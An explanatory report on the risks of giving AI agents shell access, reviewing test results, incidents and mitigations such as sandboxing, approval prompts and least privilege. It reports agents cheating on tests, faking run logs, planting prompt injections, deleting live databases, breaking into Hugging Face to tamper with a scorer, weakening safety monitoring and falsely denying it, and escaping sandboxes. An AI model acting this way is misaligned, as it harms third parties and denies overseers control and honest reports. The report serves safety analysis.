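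Asking a model afterward whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often called it allowed. Their written reasoning frequently didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

A configuration error made one exercise impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. An agent that breaks into the grader during a hacking test hasn't solved the exercise, but it has shown that it can break into a computer, whereas cheating in most other fields shows only that the score is too high.

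### Prompt injection

An agent can also do harm because an attacker has tricked it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The attack is possible because command output and the user's request reach the model as text in the same history, and the model has to infer which instructions to follow.

The agent searching the water company's reports might find a line telling it to upload the whole folder to a certain address before it continues. A model without shell access that read this line could at worst give a bad answer, but a shell agent could upload the files with a single command. Shell access therefore increases the damage a model can do if it is vulnerable to such instructions.

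Agents can also be the attackers. In AISI's 122 runs, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and carry them out. AISI's account doesn't give a success rate for such instructions.

A success rate for prompt injection is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt, as with pass@k. If each hostile document has an independent 1% chance of fooling the agent, an agent that reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of obeying at least one. At 0.1% per document, the chance is still about 10%. Real attackers can do better because they can see what failed and change the wording.

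### From tests to ordinary use

AISI's tests made dangerous conduct more likely than it is in ordinary use. The agents were trying to break into something and had no safeguards against hacking, and some believed their tasks were impossible. AISI says that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and that the configurations it tested aren't for sale. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents deceive strangers during ordinary tasks such as sorting files.

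But small tests can miss rare behavior. If an agent did something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 runs, a test with 122 runs would have a 99% chance of missing it. In a million runs of ordinary use, it would happen about 100 times. The other five models in AISI's study took no unauthorized actions in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence of safety because the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 7%.

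Whether a model believes it is being tested can distort the results. An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user, or hide what it can do. An agent that mistakes the real internet for part of a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. Run logs can show whether an agent wrote about being in a test, but models don't always write down what influences them, as the cheating results show.

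Results from tests of ability apply to ordinary use more easily than those from tests of conduct. An agent that breaks into Zero Energy has the skill to do so, whatever it believed about the network. It is less clear how well the agent would do against a company with an alert security team, and a test with safeguards off is weak evidence of what the public version will agree to do.

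## Incidents involving agents with shell access

Agents with shell access have also done damage on real systems. Some deleted data by mistake, some carried out attacks for criminals or spies, and some broke into other organizations' computers without being asked to. A model without tools could not have done most of this. Some of the incidents required a shell, while a few typed tools would have been enough for others.

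### Accidental deletions

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that builds and hosts software with AI, deleted the live database of an application it was making for the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes at the time, but it could still run commands and change the database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin got it back by restoring an earlier version.

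A similar deletion in April 2026 took nine seconds. According to Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential (a password or equivalent digital key) failed. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to contain the company's live database and its backups. The hosting company later recovered the data.

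In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and, in some cases, entire databases. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies this as an incident and notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than Crane's first-hand account.

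The agents needed access that let them delete data, but not necessarily a shell. An agent with a typed tool for changing databases could have deleted Lemkin's database, and the PocketOS deletion took a single web request. The shell may have helped the PocketOS agent get that access, since an agent that can search all the files on a computer can also find the credentials in them. A model without tools could only have suggested a destructive command for a person to run.

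### Deliberate misuse

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then extort them. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude Code ran commands for the criminal and helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

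A skilled attacker could have done much of this by running a chatbot's commands by hand, so the shell mainly saved labor. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 likewise found that most of the attackers OpenAI caught were using AI to speed up familiar methods. Other misuse needs no shell, as in another case from the August report, where a person with little technical skill had Claude write ransomware and then sold it for $400 to $1,200.

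These reports cover only the users the companies caught. They also predate models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can break into AISI's Zero Energy network, so they probably understate what an attacker could do with a current model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented attack that agents carried out on their own targeted Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. It began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag as proof. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

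According to OpenAI's technical report, the test environment was designed to give agents a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software. The agents had no direct internet connection. They got software from a shared package server inside OpenAI, which could download from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

The attack followed two months of warning signs:

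| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. |
| May 26 | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and the internet access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the server. A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue. |
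| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes, and resumes testing. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board on the server. |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
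| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and then the public. |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data into public datasets, took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used an account on another service to store files. By July 19, agents also had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

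The lasting damage to Hugging Face seems to have been limited. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first announcement, reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. But the agents could have done much more damage. One held a key that could shut down or delete running servers, and decided not to use it that way.

The agents kept writing and running new programs during this attack. A model without tools could not have carried it out, and an agent with only a few narrow typed tools would have found it much harder. Besides the shell, the agents needed an internet connection, and they relied on credentials that other people had left exposed.

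### The agents' motives

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

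Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible or nearly impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would check their run logs and reject a flag obtained that way. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face. One agent coordinated the others, assigning them to fake logs, replace the target programs and tamper with the scorer.

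Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' logs. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or logs for about 30%. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail and note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

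The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

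The investigation has some weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. The agents had also learned to falsify their own run logs, and about 7% of the logs contained faked command outputs. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful one would have been harder to notice.

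### Other unauthorized actions

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent entered the portal without an account, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file.

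OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems. The agent needed internet access, but it may not have needed a shell. It got in through a public web interface, which an agent with only a tool for sending web requests might also have been able to exploit.

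In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents must have had enough access to change the monitoring, which a model without tools would not have had. Weaker monitoring does no direct damage, but it makes later misconduct harder to notice.

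Anthropic described a milder case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. During a test, an early version of the model had instructions to escape from its sandbox and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic has since disclosed more serious cases. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents escaping from test environments and hacking other systems.

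A case at Meta shows that an agent can cause harm without running a harmful command. In March 2026, Meta confirmed a report by The Information that an internal agent had posted technical advice on a staff forum without its user's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. The agent needed forum access to post, but a chatbot could have given the same bad advice to an employee who asked for help.

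### Models, safeguards or access

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It argues that agents are now capable and persistent enough to get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, and that other developers' models will soon be able to do the same.

OpenAI's training records suggest that the problem lies partly in the models. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often, and training rewarded some of them for answers they got this way. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one experimental model. But the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the attack doesn't show that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would behave this way.

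California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's own timeline considerably supports this claim. One of its teams had seen both the message board and the internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the June 27 alert to agents using the board to move through the network, and still let the test continue. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package server, and it resumed testing two days later.

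OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This may explain why they restarted the tests, but it also means a warning had not reached the people who needed it.

Tests that OpenAI ran after the attack also suggest that safeguards matter. Using the instructions and harness from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack. Even so, a hundredfold difference means that the same model can behave very differently on the same kind of task, depending on its instructions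 and harness.

The models were at fault as well as the safeguards, since better-behaved models would not have attacked Hugging Face even without safeguards. OpenAI seems to agree. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued goals their developers didn't intend) as of security.

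The remaining explanation is that people give agents too much access. Amazon argued this after its coding agent Kiro contributed to an outage in December 2025. It blamed misconfigured permissions and said any developer tool, or a person, could have caused the same problem. This explanation fits the accidental deletions best. The Replit agent could change a live database, and the PocketOS agent came across a credential that could delete the backups as well as the data.

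It fits the Hugging Face case only in part. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package server, which made the first message board possible. But the agents in the July tests got internet access, which OpenAI had not given them, by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the server.

### What the reports leave out

Incident reports rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. The rate would be about 1 in 23,000 if these came from a million runs, or about 1 in 23 million if they came from a billion. The list can't show which rate is closer or how many cases went unnoticed, and it excludes accidents.

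The Hugging Face case comes closer to giving a rate. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the main message board and at most about 3.5% joined the attack. But among agents that found others already attacking, more than 90% joined in. The rate could be far lower for ordinary work, where the tasks can be completed and there is no message board.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of runs. But it didn't email the Australian agency until September 10, almost 12 weeks after the breach. It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later.

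SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another episode, in which outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later found more activity elsewhere, including about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

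Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune in September 2026 that no US law required these disclosures and that the transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. Voluntary disclosure makes companies hard to compare, because one that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look.

Independent investigators can correct some of this, but only within the limits a company sets. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope left out the behavior's origins in training and the adequacy of the safeguards, so there is no independent finding on either of the main explanations for the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover how the behavior arose in training and to test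 whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

Even a complete account of these incidents would not isolate the effect of the shell, because every agent had other access as well. The Replit agent had permission to change a live database, the PocketOS agent had a powerful credential, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a route to the internet and other people's credentials. Measuring the shell's contribution would require running the same agents with and without a shell, on the same tasks and with the same network and credentials. AISI's study of 122 runs did not make this comparison, and OpenAI's tests after the break-in changed the instructions and the harness instead.

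## What restricting shell access prevents and what it costs

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run commands with the same permissions as the user. Restrictions can make it harder for an agent to destroy or steal data, or reach other people's systems. Every restriction leaves some of these harms possible, and some restrictions also remove part of the capability that a shell adds.

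### An isolated container

A container gives the agent's commands their own file system and hides the rest of the computer from them. If the agent mistakenly runs a command to delete everything, it destroys only the files inthe container and in any folders the user has connected to it. The agent can't delete or steal the user's other files unless a flaw lets its commands escape the container.

An agent in a container with an open network connection can still upload any file it can read, or attack another computer. AISI's agents ran on test machines but could deceive strangers because AISI had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because a hijacked agent could send out login keys for other computers if only its file access were limited, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if only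 its network were limited.

Some sandboxes cover only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts bash commands, but its file tools run directly on the user's computer. Running all of Claude Code in a container restricts the file tools too.

Containers use few computing resources. Cheng and colleagues measured at most about 200 MB of memory per container, so 512 containers took up 5% of a large server's memory. Running the commands took less than 4% of the total time. Setting up the restrictions takes more effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

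Agents also do worse when they aren't told what the sandbox blocks. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland describe the sandbox they built for the code editor Cursor in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. At first, agents kept retrying blocked commands. Scores on Cursor's internal tests improved significantly once the harness told agents which restriction had caused a failure.

### Network limits

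Without a network connection, an agent can't send data out or reach other systems, but it can still delete local files. This protection requires closing indirect routes too. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access before the Hugging Face break-in, but they reached the internet through the server that supplied their software.

Many deployments allow some network access. Codex starts with the network off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows expected destinations, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use stored copies of pages. An allowed destination that accepts uploads can still receive stolen data.

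Blocking network access also prevents package installs and downloads. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, agents relied on these most in chemistry and rarely when working on long documents. The effect on scores might be small even in chemistry, where most models gained little from having a computer. An administrator can avoid some of the loss by installing common packages in advance.

Benchmarks tend to overstate the benefit of network access, because agents use it to find the answers. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, compared five combinations of model and harness with and without network access. On tasks from public projects, four of the five found the original code online, and all four scored higher with the network on. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, blocks the network because agents had fetched the published answer in 31% of runs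 of an earlier version. In another 6% of runs, agents had copied from earlier runs on the same computer, which running each one in a separate container would have prevented. In ordinary work, though, the user may want the agent to find an existing solution.

### Read-only files and short-lived credentials

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting files, but the agent can still read them and, with a network connection, upload them. How much the restriction limits useful work depends on the task. An agent can search reports without changing them, but it can't repair software in a read-only folder.

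A sandbox can also protect a few files in a folder that an agent is otherwise free to change. On Macs, Cursor's sandbox prevents agents from editing Git hooks, scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. An altered hook could run outside the sandbox the next time the user works with Git.

A short-lived credential stops working after a set time, such as an hour. This makes credentials left in files, like the one the PocketOS agent found, less dangerous. But that agent needed only nine seconds to delete the company's data, so a time limit would have helped only if the credential had already expired. A credential that didn't permit deletion would have prevented the loss even before it expired.

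According to Anthropic, the web version of Claude Code keeps the user's real credentials for the code-hosting site GitHub outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential for a separate program, which checks each request before adding the real credential. For example, the program can check that the agent sends changes only to the branch (a separate line of work in a project) that the user chose, but the agent can still put bad code on that branch.

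Narrow credentials can block legitimate work when the task changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack that a credential limited to reading one code repository would have prevented. The same credential would block the user's next task, fixing a failing build, because that requires write permission.

### Human approval

A person who has to approve each command can in principle prevent all three harms, but only by reading the requests and recognizing the dangerous ones. Many people say they don't always read them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle requests:

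| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Developers who check an agent's code carefully are not much more careful about its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents, but it doesn't show that knowing about the problems made them careless.

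Both surveys rely on self-reports, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports what users actually do. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

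Anthropic now has a second AI system review commands by default. The system blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to just 89.6%. The 89% figure may be optimistic, because Anthropic sells the system and clearly dangerous commands are probably easier to catch than subtly harmful ones. The company still recommends human review for major changes to live systems.

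Filters that look for dangerous text in commands are also weak. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a survey that found attackers could get past such filters in ten of the eleven agents it examined.

Sandboxing reduces the number of approval requests because the agent can act freely inside the sandbox. Anthropic saw 84% fewer requests in its own use of Claude Code. Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often, and that most of their remaining requests were for internet access. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that one sandbox is better. With 84% fewer requests, an agent that would have made 50 requests makes 8. People might read 8 requests more carefully than 50, but the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

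The main drawback of requiring approval is the time it takes. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic reviewer complete about 25% more code changes. This figure may overstate how much approval slows work, because more productive teams may have adopted the reviewer sooner.

### A fixed catalog of tools

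An administrator can also replace the shell with a fixed catalog of typed tools. An agent with no tool for deleting files or sending web requests can't do either, so the protection depends on what the catalog contains. Mak and colleagues' 60 tools for the simulated software company included ones that delete files and projects, create file-sharing links, and send messages. An agent that followed a prompt injection could have used them to destroy or leak data without a shell.

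The performance loss from limiting agents to a fixed catalog of tools is better measured than the loss from any other restriction. Replacing bash with typed tools lowered agents' scores by about 25 points in the simulated company and 6 on APEX-Agents. Letting agents write programs that called the tools recovered little or none of this loss.

These losses came from a minority of tasks. Bash scored higher in 46% of task-model pairs in the simulated company and in 23% on APEX-Agents. In most of the other pairs, the two agents scored the same, sometimes because both failed. An organization could therefore limit the loss by using a catalog for most work and a shell only for tasks that need one.

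The shell on APEX-Agents was also restricted: it limited which files the agent could reach and how long commands could run, and it removed stored settings, which often include credentials. It still did better than the catalog, so a restricted shell can keep at least part of its advantage. Mak and colleagues didn't test an unrestricted shell on these tasks, so how much the restrictions reduced performance is unknown. They recommend bash wherever an organization can isolate it, and programs that call typed tools where its policies require a fixed catalog.

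### The access needed to summarize a folder

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to set an agent's permissions for the current task instead of granting them permanently.

Suppose an agent has to summarize a water company's five annual reports. The table compares the access this task requires with the access an agent has with all of its user's permissions.

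| Access to | Needed for the summary | With the user's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The reports | read | read, change, delete |
| Other files | none | every file the user can open |
| Place to write | one new folder | anywhere the user can write |
| Network | none | open |
| Credentials | none | any in the user's files |

A single command can start a container with roughly the access in the middle column:

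```
docker run --rm -it --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v "$PWD/reports:/reports:ro" -v "$PWD/summary:/summary" \
  python:3.13-slim bash
```

`--network none` disables the container's network access, and `--read-only` prevents changes to the container's own files. The agent can read the reports, write to the summary folder, and use temporary storage that is deleted afterward. The harness runs outside the container and passes commands in, so it can still reach the model.

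If one of the reports contains an instruction to upload the whole folder and the agent tries to follow it, the upload fails. The agent could still write a false summary or include a harmful link in it. The text the agent reads still goes to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs locally.

These limits should hardly hinder the agent, since the earlier search of the same reports used only `wc`, `grep`, `sed` and Python. If the reports were scanned images, the agent would also need software for reading them, which the user would have to install in advance.

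Agents often have much more access than this. According to LangChain's documentation, the shell tool in this popular framework for building agents prints a warning that it "has no safeguards by default". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds that an agent can typically use all of its tools, even those the current task doesn't need. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers said they restricted their agents' access. Some products have tighter limits by default. Codex, for example, turns off network access and confines the agent to the current project.

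### Can the gains survive tight limits?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions for each task are now practical. Companies could never set up new permissions for every task an employee did, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out what access the task needs when assigning it. The paper adds that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable it becomes. This protects against misuse only if the agent can't reach other credentials. The PocketOS agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that nobody had meant to give them.

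*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful about restricting access, because much of an agent's value comes from its freedom to choose how to do a task. Task descriptions can also be ambiguous, and an attacker who alters one may get the agent more access than the task needs. The paper recommends judging authorization systems by how often they refuse legitimate actions and how much they burden users, as well as by how many attacks they prevent.

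The optimistic view is more convincing for predictable work than for tasks where an agent has to improvise. Searching known files and running calculations require little access, and these account for much of what a shell adds. But in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task, nobody could easily have listed in advance the programs that the agent installed. Under tight limits, the agent would have had to ask for more access, and a person might have approved the request without reading it.

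Agents could also learn to use less of the access they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid this. On 400 tasks, the training reduced the use of unnecessary access by 7 percentage points without reducing the model's other abilities. They conclude that such training adds a useful layer of control but doesn't replace sandboxes and permission checks.
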